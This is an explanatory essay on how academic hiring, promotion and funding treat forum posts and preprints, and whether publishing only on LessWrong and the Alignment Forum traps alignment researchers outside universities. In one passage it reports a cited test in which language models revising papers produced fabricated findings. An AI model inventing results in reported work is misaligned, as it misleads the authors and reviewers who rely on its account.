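# How academia counts forum posts and preprints, and what that means for the careers of alignment researchers

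## Where alignment research is published, and how universities choose and fund researchers

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend. In experimental work, researchers train a model, try to provoke deception or disobedience, and look for a method that prevents it. Theoretical work is closer to mathematics or philosophy and concerns how an artificial agent would reason and pursue goals. Alignment researchers work in universities, in AI companies, and in an independent safety sector of non-profits, training programmes and individuals living on research grants.

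Alignment researchers publish much of their work without peer review, in which outside experts assess whether a journal or conference should accept a paper. They post it on LessWrong, a public discussion site, on the smaller and linked Alignment Forum, or on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers for anyone to read. Universities and public funders usually reward papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals and conferences, so a person can be well known among alignment researchers and look almost unpublished to a professor reading their job application. Whether such people can still move to a university, or find after some years that it is too hard to leave the independent ecosystem, depends on how both systems work in practice.

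### Four kinds of publication

| Form | Who checks it before it appears | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Nobody, for most established users; a site moderator, for a newcomer's first post | Minutes to a few days |
| Preprint | The server's moderators, for topic and basic scholarly form | A few working days |
| Conference paper | Usually three or more expert reviewers, plus a senior researcher who weighs their reports | About four months to a decision |
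| Journal article | An editor and two or three expert reviewers, often over several rounds | Several months to well over a year |

A forum post is a piece of research on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, open to public comments and votes. A preprint is an academic paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Machine learning conferences generally let authors post a preprint while reviewers are still reading the paper, so it may be on arXiv in May and in a conference programme by the autumn. For most academics, a preprint is a step towards peer-reviewed publication. Some alignment researchers stop at the preprint, for reasons such as lack of time or doubt that reviewers would understand the work.

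Speed matters so much in these choices because of the conference calendar. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. Authors can submit a rejected paper to ICLR, another large conference, a week or two later and get a decision in January. If ICLR rejects it too, they can try a third, ICML, and hear back in May. Each rejection delays publication by roughly four months. That is still faster than a journal, but much slower than posting on a website, where the first criticism may arrive within the hour.

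The Alignment Forum's founders compared it with journals and conferences in *Welcome & FAQ!*, a 2021 text that the site still displays. They concede that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to organise discussion, but argue that a forum offers immediate publication, easy linking and distributed rating of quality, which they call "peer review", in quotation marks. This rating differs from academic peer review, in which reviewers must read the paper through and recommend for or against it, and an editor or committee acts on their reviews. Nobody has to read a forum post, and votes on it do not lead to an acceptance that an author could list on a CV.

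### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about human reasoning. It still takes posts on almost any subject, though AI now dominates. Anyone can open an account. Moderators read each newcomer's first post or comment and, according to the site's guide for new users, hold submissions about AI to a particularly high standard. At first, new users can make only one post a week and three comments a day. Moderators list rejected submissions on a public page.

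Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Under the guidelines in LessWrong's FAQ, people are meant to vote up what they want to see more of and down what they want to see less of. Votes from users with more karma count for more. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can upvote an interesting argument while marking it as wrong. A post's karma therefore reflects how much the site's regulars wanted to see posts like it, which can be useful to an alignment researcher who knows the site. It doesn't guarantee that anybody checked a proof or reran an experiment. Commenters sometimes do this, but it depends on who reads the post.

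The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and is run by the same team as LessWrong, where everything on the forum also appears. The forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its FAQ. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Non-members can submit work, which goes up on LessWrong immediately. The forum's staff or members then decide within three days whether to accept it to the forum, and they give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. Membership is by invitation, normally after several existing members have become enthusiastic about someone's work, and a professional job in alignment is not enough, according to the FAQ. The forum's karma score is separate from LessWrong's.

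*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 post by a PhD student in machine learning, complained about that system. The student had applied three times, heard nothing, and learned only through a friend that the usual way in was to write on LessWrong and wait. An administrator replied that the team does not answer individual applications, that members act more as curators than as authors, and that the researchers the team had consulted overwhelmingly refused to take part in an open forum because most open forums are poor. The administrator also argued that closed discussion is normal in academia. The student answered that anyone may submit a paper to a conference, and that getting a safety paper into one had been easier than getting a post onto the forum. This is one person's experience, and the forum made submission easier for non-members a few months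 later. Still, it shows that the Alignment Forum is selective, contrary to a common view. Selection depends on trust and reputation inside one community, and leaves no records that outsiders can read.

LessWrong has since tightened its own screening of submissions, mainly because of AI-written ones. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, reported in December 2025 that new content had more than tripled over the year and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI text. Early in 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put AI-written passages in labelled blocks, and extended its automatic rejection of posts with high AI-detection scores to established users.

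### What researchers published where, in 2022 and since

The best survey of the field's publishing habits is now more than four years old. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected the field's writing up to March 2022: 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers, and several thousand blog posts, reports, transcripts and wiki entries. Output on the two main platforms had grown from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400. Most forum posts had one author or a handful, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60.

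To see what kind of work went where, the team converted each title and abstract (or a post's opening paragraphs) into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An algorithm then sorted the items into five clusters, which the researchers named based on who wrote in them and which words recurred. Work in the three mainly theoretical clusters, on the foundations of alignment, the learning of human values, and AI governance, tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. The other two clusters were applied, covering the alignment of agents that act in an environment and of tools such as language models, and that work tended to go to arXiv.

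In the agent cluster, four of the five most prolific authors (Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell) were professors at Berkeley. In the foundations cluster, two of the top three, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The division between platforms was therefore partly a division between employers. Readers' tastes explain less of it. When the Alignment Forum polled 34 of its early users, they rated their appetite for new theoretical work at 4.4 out of 5 and for new machine learning work at 4.2.

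The ratio of 2,138 to 707 deserves little weight. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their arXiv count fell sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing, and suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's main AI section, where it found 4,621 more. The classifier was only moderately accurate, so that figure surely includes papers that few people would call alignment research. With these papers added, arXiv output grew about as fast as the forum's. The finding about theory and applied work is more reliable, because the clusters changed little when the new papers were added.

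Members of the same team also surveyed alignment researchers in 2022 about what software might help them. Twenty-two people answered, and about half said they communicated their research primarily on the Alignment Forum. Even in a random sample of that size, an even split would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. These respondents had volunteered in response to an online post, and people who read such posts are probably more likely than others to publish that way. The survey is more useful for how respondents described their work. One spent 45 per cent of the time writing and editing blog posts, and explained that much of this was working things out along the way. Another turned notes into forum posts because writing for an audience made the assumptions explicit and let somebody else take the idea further. Posts like these are part of working out ideas,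 and conversion, the rewriting of a post as a paper, is a separate job done later, if at all.

Later counts measure different things, but they show that reviewed venues, which published very little safety research when the Alignment Forum was new, now accept it in large numbers. Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten reviewed conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how little safety research deals with harm to Black people. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over the same period, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. Silva's definition of safety includes misuse and security as well as alignment, so the number of alignment papers is smaller.

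The growth appears to be mostly on the applied side of the 2022 map, though. Silva found that 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are scores that a program computes from a model's output. Conceptual work like that in the forum's foundations cluster rarely produces such scores, so it could account for little more than the remaining 6 per cent.

Alignment researchers still publish on the Alignment Forum as well as at conferences. For a review of technical safety work in 2025, Arb Research, a research consultancy, processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every Alignment Forum post, and ended with about 800 links. Its staff admitted that they mostly caught work that could already be a paper. Academic reviews tend to include fewer kinds of work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research, and acknowledges that arXiv is often the first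 outlet for safety work and that its method left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum altogether. Job applicants have no equivalent of a review's limitations section in which to note such a gap.

### How universities hire, promote and fund

Academic careers turn on three kinds of decision, and different people make each of them.

Hiring starts with a search committee of professors from the department, who may receive several hundred applications for one post. Each application contains a CV, a statement of research plans, usually something on teaching, and letters from senior researchers who know the applicant. Nobody reads every application closely, so committee members choose the handful they will interview by looking at where applicants have published and how often as lead author, who wrote their letters, who supervised their doctorates, and whether their topics fit the advertised area.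 A machine learning professor can assess a list of NeurIPS and ICML papers in seconds, but may have no idea what 200 karma on the Alignment Forum means and has little reason to find out at this stage. Finalists then visit, give a talk and meet the staff, after which the department votes and a dean approves the offer. A candidate's research topic can count against them, as can where they published. The student who complained about forum membership in 2021 also reported that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in these talks, for fear of losing the offer. Conferences have accepted a lot of safety work since then, so that fear may have faded.

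Universities in the United States decide around a professor's sixth year whether to grant tenure, a permanent post that they can end only for serious cause. British universities no longer grant tenure in that form, but they review staff at the end of probation and again at each promotion. In these reviews, a committee weighs one person's file against the university's written criteria. The file contains publications, a research statement, teaching evaluations, grant income, and letters from senior academics elsewhere who were asked for a frank opinion. The case then goes through a faculty or college committee to the university's leadership. Many of the readers at these later stages come from other disciplines, such as history or chemistry. They cannot judge an alignment paper themselves, so they rely on the letters and on the reputation of the places where it appeared.

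In grant review, the funder's staff first remove proposals that break the eligibility rules, which often require the applicant to be a university or other recognised institution. Outside experts then score the rest based on the project plan, the budget and a short CV for each lead researcher, and a panel ranks them. Funding staff make the final choice, usually following the panel's ranking closely. Reviewers give the most weight to the proposal and use the publication record to judge whether the applicant can finish the project. A reviewer with many proposals to read will look for that record in familiar journals and conferences.

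Where researchers are expected to publish varies by discipline, which gives alignment researchers in computer science an advantage. In most sciences, researchers discuss their work at conferences and publish the finished version in journals. The leading computer science conferences review full papers, reject most of them and publish the rest in permanent proceedings, which departments treat as the main record of a career. An experimental alignment researcher can therefore build a conventional record on a four-month cycle. Someone whose forum posts concern decision theory or the logic of agents may fit better in a philosophy or mathematics department, where researchers are still expected to publish in journals and can wait more than a year for each paper.

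## The argument that informal publishing locks researchers in

A search committee that counts peer-reviewed papers will find nothing to count in an application from someone who has published only on the Alignment Forum. The lock-in argument goes further. It holds that such a researcher finds it harder to leave the independent safety ecosystem with each year spent there, because every new post adds to a reputation that few people elsewhere recognise. Someone who stays out of preference is not locked in, and neither is someone whom universities would have turned away in any case, for lack of a doctorate for example. The argument concerns people who could once have moved and who now stay mainly because past choices have made leaving too costly. It needs four premises:

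- Academic evaluators give forum posts little credit.
- People who publish on the forums do not also build a peer-reviewed record.
- Turning old posts into papers later costs a lot of time.
- No other exit is open, such as a job at an AI company.

The argument depends mostly on researchers lacking a peer-reviewed record. A candidate with five conference papers is not harmed if a committee ignores their forum posts, and has no need to turn those posts into papers. This premise is also the one that varies most from person to person. Evaluators probably treat forum posts much the same whoever wrote them, but some alignment researchers publish at NeurIPS every year and others have never submitted anything. Theorists, who favour the Alignment Forum, are more likely to lack peer-reviewed papers than people who run experiments on language models.

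The conclusion weakens if any of the four premises fails, though in different ways. If evaluators gave credit for posts, the posts would themselves be a record. If converting posts into papers were quick, a researcher could spend a few months on it before applying, and informal publishing would only delay a move. If AI companies hired freely from the forums, researchers might still be unable to get university jobs, but they would not be stuck in grant-funded work. If, for illustration, each premise held for 80 per cent of forum authors, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41 per cent of them. In practice the premises overlap more than that, because people who have never written a paper probably also take longest to convert a post. The argument is therefore stronger for them than for the average forum author, and weaker for everyone else.

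### The dispute under David Krueger's post

David Krueger, a machine learning professor now at the University of Montreal, set off a long exchange about informal publishing with a LessWrong post in 2023. He retold, in stylised form, a few conversations from the year before with safety researchers outside academia, whom he had urged to write for machine learning conferences. They objected that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger suggested that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read.

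Krueger also offered an explanation he called cynical, that not publishing in academic venues protects researchers from competition. This is because newcomers have to talk to the people already in the area, who can act as gatekeepers, and no outsider with more experience comes in to demolish the work. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. His point was about incentives, which can influence people who never think about them.

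This evidence is thin because it rests on one participant's memory of a handful of conversations. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a feature article published in late 2025 by Transformer, an online publication about AI, repeated the three reasons but did not count how many researchers would give them.

The claim that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. By Silva's count, peer-reviewed conferences have since accepted far more safety research. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of models, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. In the same article, some academics who work on language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world rediscover existing methods because they avoid mainstream venues. Even if the claim were true, it would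 not help a researcher apply to a university that has never heard of them, because their colleagues would not be on the hiring committee.

Not knowing how to write a paper matters much more for lock-in. David Manheim, who writes both for peer-reviewed outlets and for the forums, worried in the comments that many people had never written a peer-reviewed paper, and so never developed the skills and could never move to more academic outlets. He also argued that some work that looks like progress to its authors would collapse quickly under review, because it duplicates research they have not read. The lock-in argument extends his worry from outlets to jobs, which seems fair, since a committee wants evidence that a candidate can already publish. But "never" is too strong. Doctoral students start without the skill, and most acquire it in a few years, often with a supervisor rewriting their drafts.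 Independent researchers usually have nobody whose job that is, so they learn more slowly and at their own expense. Manheim conceded that he might be underestimating how much effort learning takes a beginner, though he thought that mentors in the community could greatly reduce it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who has worked full-time on alignment since 2021, mostly through neuroscience, disagreed with much of this. In two years he had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, and he had no immediate plans to. He argued that conference papers take time away from research, and that for some people they would cut both research and communication with other alignment researchers by half or more. He wrote that everyone already has an incentive to favour visible signs of progress over progress itself, because those signs bring grants, jobs and status. Anyone who wants the style and citability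 of a paper can post a preprint without peer review. His remark about jobs gives the lock-in argument considerable support, because a person without the visible signs will have fewer jobs to choose from.

Halving looks too high if it refers only to the writing. Manheim later estimated that converting one post into a preprint takes about 150 hours, or roughly 8 per cent of an 1,800-hour working year. A researcher would have to convert six posts a year to lose half their time. Byrnes makes a better point when he adds that the loss is much greater if aiming at a conference changes what people choose to work on. Counting hours would not measure that loss.

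Byrnes also thought that he reached neuroscientists better without journals. He writes posts aimed at them, emails them questions about their papers, and asks for comments on drafts that discuss their work. He was confident that far more of them knew his ideas in detail than would have if he had spent the same hours on journal articles. Later publications give this some support. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, has a subsection on his "series of blog posts". It does not evaluate his proposal separately, since the proposal overlaps with others it covers, but calls it a valuable synthesis and an accessible introduction for people in AI safety. In Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an author who had proposed a related idea in 2016 explains at length Byrnes's theory that a mostly fixed part of the brain supplies the training signals for a part that learns. The author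 endorses this broad picture but notes that its details are far from validated.

Two publications show that a forum author's ideas can reach well beyond the forum, though they cannot show that journal articles would have done worse. They are also evidence against the suggestion that informal publishing keeps competitors out, since anyone could read Byrnes's posts and build on them without needing a gatekeeper's approval. Other commenters had made the same objection to Krueger, and one pointed out that authors who only post are more exposed, because others can take their ideas and collect the citations. Another thought boredom was the more likely explanation, and that people exaggerate the burden of academic writing and reviewing because they dislike doing them.

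Byrnes is a poor test of lock-in, though. He had a physics doctorate from Berkeley and a postdoctoral post at Harvard before he started, so he already had the training that Manheim feared others would miss. Someone replied to him that he was unusually proactive, and that early-career researchers without a doctorate would struggle to be taken seriously without a more legible record. He has since moved from grant funding to Astera, a non-profit institute. His example shows that the ideas could spread beyond the ecosystem, but not whether a less qualified author could move into a university.

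### What converting three posts would cost

The figure of 150 hours comes from comments under a forum post that urged alignment researchers to put their work on arXiv. Issa Rice logged 89 hours turning a post about why people work on the foundations of alignment into a preprint, and Manheim, the co-author, guessed at a further 20 to 60 hours. The total is therefore between 109 and 149 hours, so 150 is roughly the top of that range. Manheim estimated about 100 hours, spread over several people, for expanding another post into a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people start aiming at it. For a report compiled from a much larger project, he estimated a few dozen extra hours and a couple of thousand dollars of editing.

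All of these conversions ended on arXiv, so the figures leave out replies to reviewers and revisions between submissions. They also apply only when the research is already done. One commenter's rule of thumb was that a post with less than 300 hours of work behind it probably does not belong on arXiv, and many forum posts would fall short of that.

Take, as an illustration, a researcher with three solid posts and no papers. At 150 hours each, conversion takes 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work. The researcher then submits all three papers to a large machine learning conference and sends any that reviewers reject to the next one. Suppose that each paper has the same chance *p* of acceptance in every round, independently of the others, and write *q* = 1 − *p* for the chance of rejection. After *n* rounds a given paper is still without a home with probability *q*ⁿ, so all three have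 found one with probability (1 − *q*ⁿ)³. The expected number of rounds until the last acceptance is

$$E = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\left[1-(1-q^n)^3\right] = \frac{3}{1-q}-\frac{3}{1-q^2}+\frac{1}{1-q^3}$$

With *p* at 25 per cent, this is 12 − 6.86 + 1.73, or about 6.9 rounds. With *p* at 50 per cent, it is 6 − 4 + 1.14, or about 3.1 rounds. The times in the table are based on four months a round and start from the first submission.

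| Illustrative outcome for three papers | 25% chance per round | 50% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait until all three are accepted | 27 months | 13 months |
| Expected wait until the first is accepted | 7 months | 5 months |
| Chance of all three within two rounds | 8% | 42% |
| Chance of at least one within two rounds | 82% | 98% |

The 25 per cent is close to the acceptance rate for ordinary submissions to NeurIPS. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5 per cent, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The four-month round is an average over the conference calendar; NeurIPS takes more than four and a half months, by the dates in its *Call For Papers 2026*.

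An acceptance rate of 25 per cent may be too pessimistic for an author who never withdraws a submission. ICLR (2026) reported 5,355 acceptances, which is 27 per cent of its 19,525 valid submissions but 39 per cent of the 13,763 that received a decision. Authors withdrew most of the others. At 39 per cent, the expected wait for all three papers would be about 17 months. The actual wait is probably longer, because authors are more likely to withdraw a paper when its reviews are bad.

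A one-year grant would not cover the whole process on any of these assumptions. The 450 hours take up about a quarter of the working year, leaving time for two decisions. At 25 per cent a round, the researcher would most probably end the grant with one or two accepted papers, and would have all three only one time in twelve. The wait is as long as 27 months because it runs until the last of the three papers is accepted. If one accepted paper were enough to reassure a committee, the wait would average seven months, plus the writing.

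The assumption of a constant, independent chance matters more than the exact percentages. A paper with a real flaw might never get in, and if even one of the three had no chance, the expected wait for the full set would be infinite. A good paper improves between rounds and should beat the average. The NeurIPS chairs describe their process as noisy. Submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, less experienced people handled more papers, and existing reviewers are not always qualified to judge new topics. This noise makes the result of each resubmission partly independent of earlier ones, which roughly matches the formula's assumption.

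Conceptual posts are less likely to be accepted. At a machine learning conference, they fit best in a track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report experiments. In 2025, the pilot year of its position paper track, NeurIPS selected 40 of 496 candidates, about 8 per cent. At that rate, a paper would need 12 or 13 attempts on average. A theorist would usually do better to submit to a philosophy or mathematics journal, despite the longer wait.

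### Which costs language models have reduced

Rice and Manheim did their conversion before language models could draft a usable paper, so the 150-hour figure is out of date. According to Manheim, much of that time went into writing more text, making figures and adding citations, which he thought improved the paper. Changing to a scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system most technical authors use, also took time but didn't improve the paper. Models now do the restyling and typesetting quickly, but the saving on layout alone is small, since another forum author was already paying someone only about $200 to do it by hand.

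*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. It concludes that AI can substantially reduce the work of drafting, formatting and answering reviewers, but that revisions requiring new experiments or scientific judgement are harder to automate. In one test it cites, models revised 12 ICLR papers in response to reviews. Their versions were much worse than the human authors' final versions, and some contained fabricated findings. The review's main literature search ended on 1 July 2026 and models have improved since, so that gap has probably narrowed.

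Submission counts suggest that people who work alone on theory have gained most. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70 per cent within a year, with no such rise in experimental particle physics. The break in the overall trend came around the turn of 2026, just after the release of models that could work on long tasks by themselves. An author of theoretical forum posts is in much the same position as these mathematicians, with no laboratory to run and often no co-authors to share the typing. (Since October 2026 arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month, which would hardly delay someone with three.)

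How much LLMs save an ordinary author is less clear. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that arXiv authors who adopted the tools went on to post 36 per cent more preprints than those who did not. But Wang and colleagues describe a re-analysis that found a similar rise in simulations where the tools had no effect. The method dates adoption from the first paper that a detector flags, and a flag is more likely when an author is already writing more.

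Faster writing also doesn't shorten the wait for peer review. If the tools cut each conversion from 150 hours to 50, the researcher in the example would save 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks, but would still wait 27 months on average for all three acceptances. Other researchers save time too, and in a study that Wang and colleagues cite, annual growth in ICLR submissions rose from 25 per cent before ChatGPT to 59 per cent after it. AI also lets forum authors who never learned academic style imitate it, but good prose is becoming a weaker signal of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, more complex writing was associated with better peer-review results for papers written without AI help, and with worse results for papers written with it.

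The tools may help more with the lack of a supervisor. Wang and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment on 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, in which AI feedback made authors about 13 per cent more likely to revise within a month. The effect was larger for authors with less access to established feedback networks, a group that must include many independent alignment researchers. The experiment is the best evidence so far that the gap Manheim worried about has become easier to close, although a revised paper may still be rejected.

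### Whether other exits are open

The premise that no other exit exists looks at first like the weakest of the four. According to Transformer, AI companies and non-profits do a growing share of safety research, with more money and speed than universities can manage. But non-profits depend on much the same donors as individual grantees do. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into this area since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. A researcher who moves from a personal grant to a salaried non-profit job gains some security, but both the grant and the job would be at risk if a few funders changed their minds.

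Researchers who publish informally can also work at AI companies, which for many people are a better option than a university. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry if they want to study the most advanced models. It is hard to call someone with that option trapped. But a company job can still keep them out of academia later, because companies have restricted what their staff publish since about 2022. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewing papers before release, and colleagues avoiding projects they did not expect to get cleared. Someone who moved from the forums to such a company might have no more peer-reviewed papers after five years than when they started.

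Some researchers do not currently want an exit of any kind. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described people who expect human-level AI within two years and see no time for writing papers. On that forecast, a university post some years away is worth very little, so skipping papers is a reasonable choice and they lose nothing they value. They do lose out if human-level AI takes longer than they expect, or if the grants stop before it arrives.

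## What promotion documents and job advertisements say

The lock-in argument assumes that academic evaluators give forum posts little credit. Many universities publish their criteria for review, promotion and tenure, so outsiders can at least check what evaluators are told to reward.

### Counting what the criteria mention

Most of the evidence comes from the review, promotion and tenure project, which Erin McKiernan, Juan Pablo Alperin and colleagues began in 2016. *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work* (Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues, 2019) describes how they gathered the documents. They drew a random sample of US and Canadian universities, with separate quotas for research universities, master's-level universities and undergraduate colleges. An appeal on social media and mailing lists brought in few documents, so they searched university websites and sent at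 least 915 emails to professors. They collected 864 documents from 129 universities, including staff handbooks, union agreements, forms, and the criteria of 381 departments, schools and faculties. They searched these for particular terms and counted a university as mentioning a term if any of its documents contained it.

The results for research outputs come from a summary by McKiernan, Alperin and colleagues in *Opportunities for review, promotion, and tenure reform*. The ranges reflect differences between types of university.

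| Output | Universities whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Traditional outputs, such as journal articles, books and conference proceedings | Over 90% |
| Software | 36–65% |
| Preprints | 5–23% |
| Data | 6–16% |
| Blogs | Far fewer than traditional outputs; no separate figure |

Universities that did name newer outputs often made clear that these would count for less than traditional ones.

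The preprint figures probably overstate how welcome preprints were in 2016 and 2017. A university was counted if even one department mentioned preprints, and a clause that marked preprints down counted the same as one that welcomed them. But many of the documents were undated and some went back to 2000, before most biologists had posted a preprint, so a repeat today would surely find more mentions. The project's leaders also have a view on what universities should do. *Imagining the “open” university* (McKiernan, 2017) recommended that universities count preprints, though not necessarily as highly as reviewed articles, and value blogging as outreach. This view affects their commentary more than their counts, which come from simple text searches.

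A second study, *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties* (Rice, Raffoul and colleagues, 2020), looked at biomedical faculties around the world. (The lead author is Danielle Rice, not the Issa Rice who logged the hours of conversion.) The team randomly selected 170 universities from the Leiden ranking, which compares universities by their publications. Of these, 146 had a biomedical faculty, and the team obtained guidelines from 92. Two readers separately checked each guideline against 12 criteria the team had set beforehand.

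Publications appeared in 95 per cent of the guidelines and grant funding in 67 per cent. Three universities mentioned alternative measures of sharing research, such as attention on social media, one mentioned data sharing, and none mentioned open-access publishing. About a third specified a number of papers, ranging from one in total to 53 in ten years.

Preprints were not among the 12 criteria, so the study does not show whether any of these faculties would accept one. Rice and colleagues label the 95 per cent figure "peer reviewed publications", but they checked only whether a guideline mentioned required publications. A few guidelines may therefore have required papers without requiring peer review.

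### Where self-published work fits

Individual clauses in promotion documents are a better guide than percentages to how a committee would classify a forum post, and the ones that Alperin and colleagues reproduce differ a good deal. In 2014 the anthropology department at Purdue University warned that self-published, inadequately refereed or online work "may be given little or no stature as evidence of scholarly accomplishment". Sociologists at the University of Central Florida were less concerned about the medium, and told candidates that what matters is "the rigor of the peer review process and the quality of the papers". Even a good forum post fails the first of these criteria, because it has not been through peer review.

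Memorial University of Newfoundland was far more permissive. Its committees could consider papers in journals without referees, and even "unpublished research including current work in progress". A forum post could count under this rule, but so could a draft that nobody else has read, which leaves the committee almost complete discretion.

Many universities count writing for people outside academia as service, which is valued less than research and teaching. The psychology department at the University of Guelph normally counted magazine articles and trade books as service. For the physical sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, professional service "can strengthen but may not serve as the basis for the candidate's case". Under such a rule, forum posts counted as service could not earn someone promotion on their own.

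Alignment posts may not belong under service, though. Most clauses of this kind concern academics who explain research to the public, whereas an alignment researcher may publish a new result on the forum for other specialists. Kalamazoo College, a small undergraduate college, counted work as scholarship if it came directly out of the person's expertise and involved "the generation of new ways of thinking". A post with an original argument about how artificial agents reason could meet that definition, but a beginner's introduction to the same topic could not. The candidate would still have to persuade a committee that the argument was new, without a referee's report as evidence.

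### Computer science

Alignment researchers who want a university post are most likely to apply to computer science departments, which have their own guidance. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, whose members include most of the large computing departments in North America, published a memo for deans and committees from other fields. In it, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman defended the field's reliance on conference papers and argued that the software and other things computer scientists build are also evidence of achievement, which a count of journal articles would miss. In a second memo, published in 2015, Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider addressed the growing number of papers that young researchers felt they had to produce. They advised departments to judge job candidates on their best one or two publications and tenure candidates on their most important three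 to five, which may include systems and other artefacts.

A department that followed the 2015 advice would make it much easier for forum authors to move into academia. They would need only one or two strong papers to compete on equal terms. In the earlier example, the expected wait was seven months for a first acceptance and 27 months for all three. But the advice is not binding, and applicants cannot tell from outside whether a committee follows it. It also helps people who build things more than it helps theorists, because a widely used tool for testing whether models deceive their users is an artefact in the memo's sense, while an essay on decision theory is harder to present as one.

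University-wide and faculty-wide rules can be less accommodating. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, quote the 2012 guidelines of the University of Alberta's science faculty, which includes a well-known computing department. The criterion its evaluators used most was "the quality and quantity of published work in refereed venues of international stature". "Venues" covers conferences as well as journals, so an experimental alignment researcher with NeurIPS papers would do well, but preprints and forum posts don't meet the criterion.

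Citation counts might seem to offer another way in, since 85 per cent of the physical science and mathematics departments that Alperin and colleagues examined at research universities mentioned citations or similar metrics. An arXiv preprint can gather hundreds of citations without ever going through review. Forum posts gain less, because many of the references to them are links in other posts, which citation indexes do not count. Some formulas would also shut out preprints. In 2015 the Institute of Environmental Sustainability at Loyola University Chicago scored each article by multiplying two numbers:

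$$\text{article impact factor} = \text{journal impact factor} \times \text{citations}$$

The journal impact factor is roughly the average number of recent citations per article in a journal. Preprints and NeurIPS papers aren't published in journals, so they have no impact factor, even if they have 500 citations. Alignment researchers are unlikely to apply to that institute, but it is a clear example of the journal-based counting that the Computing Research Association was trying to keep out of computing.

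Job advertisements are usually vaguer than promotion criteria. A US department hiring an assistant professor in machine learning typically asks for a doctorate but doesn't specify a number of papers. British universities usually publish a list of essential criteria, which for a lectureship tends to include a record of high-quality publications. A department that wants someone in AI safety normally lists it as a preferred area without changing these requirements. The doctorate is therefore often the only requirement that would exclude a forum author before anyone looks at their work.

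### Clauses that admit preprints

ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in the life sciences, lists universities and institutes that accept them in hiring or promotion. These are some of the clearest examples of institutions that count preprints.

| Institution | Decision | What it accepts or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Crick Institute, London | Hiring and reviews of group leaders | Preprints as citations |
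| University of California, San Francisco (bioengineering) | Hiring | Preprints listed on the CV, with a DOI (a permanent identifier) |
| University of California, Santa Cruz (biology, 2016) | Hiring | A list of papers and preprints, with nothing still "in preparation" |
| Rockefeller University (2016 and 2018) | Hiring | Relevant publications, or submitted manuscripts and preprints |
| New York University School of Medicine | Tenure track | Five to seven recent papers, preprints or articles in press |
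| University of Virginia School of Data Science | Tenure | Use of preprints, as one sign of open scholarship |

Almost all of these clauses are in the life sciences, where preprints were new and applicants needed to be told they could list them. Machine learning researchers have put preprints on their CVs for years without being asked to, so the lack of similar clauses in computer science is weak evidence that committees there ignore preprints. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints*, a review of preprints in the life sciences, describes the changes at New York University and a few other institutions as bright spots, but says that universities have generally changed their assessment rules more slowly than journals have. Funders have also moved faster than universities.

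The data science school at Virginia is the closest of the six to alignment research. It requires a commitment to open scholarship for tenure, which candidates can show with preprints, shared data and software, and papers in open-access journals. But the requirement does not make a preprint equal to a reviewed paper, and a candidate who met it without any reviewed papers would probably still be denied tenure.

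The other clauses mostly treat a preprint as a recent paper on its way to a journal. Rockefeller listed preprints with submitted manuscripts, and New York University listed them with articles in press. Eighteen French doctoral schools go further and treat a preprint as equal to a good journal article when they assess students for the doctorate, but only if it has been recommended by Peer Community In, a service through which researchers peer-review preprints without a journal.

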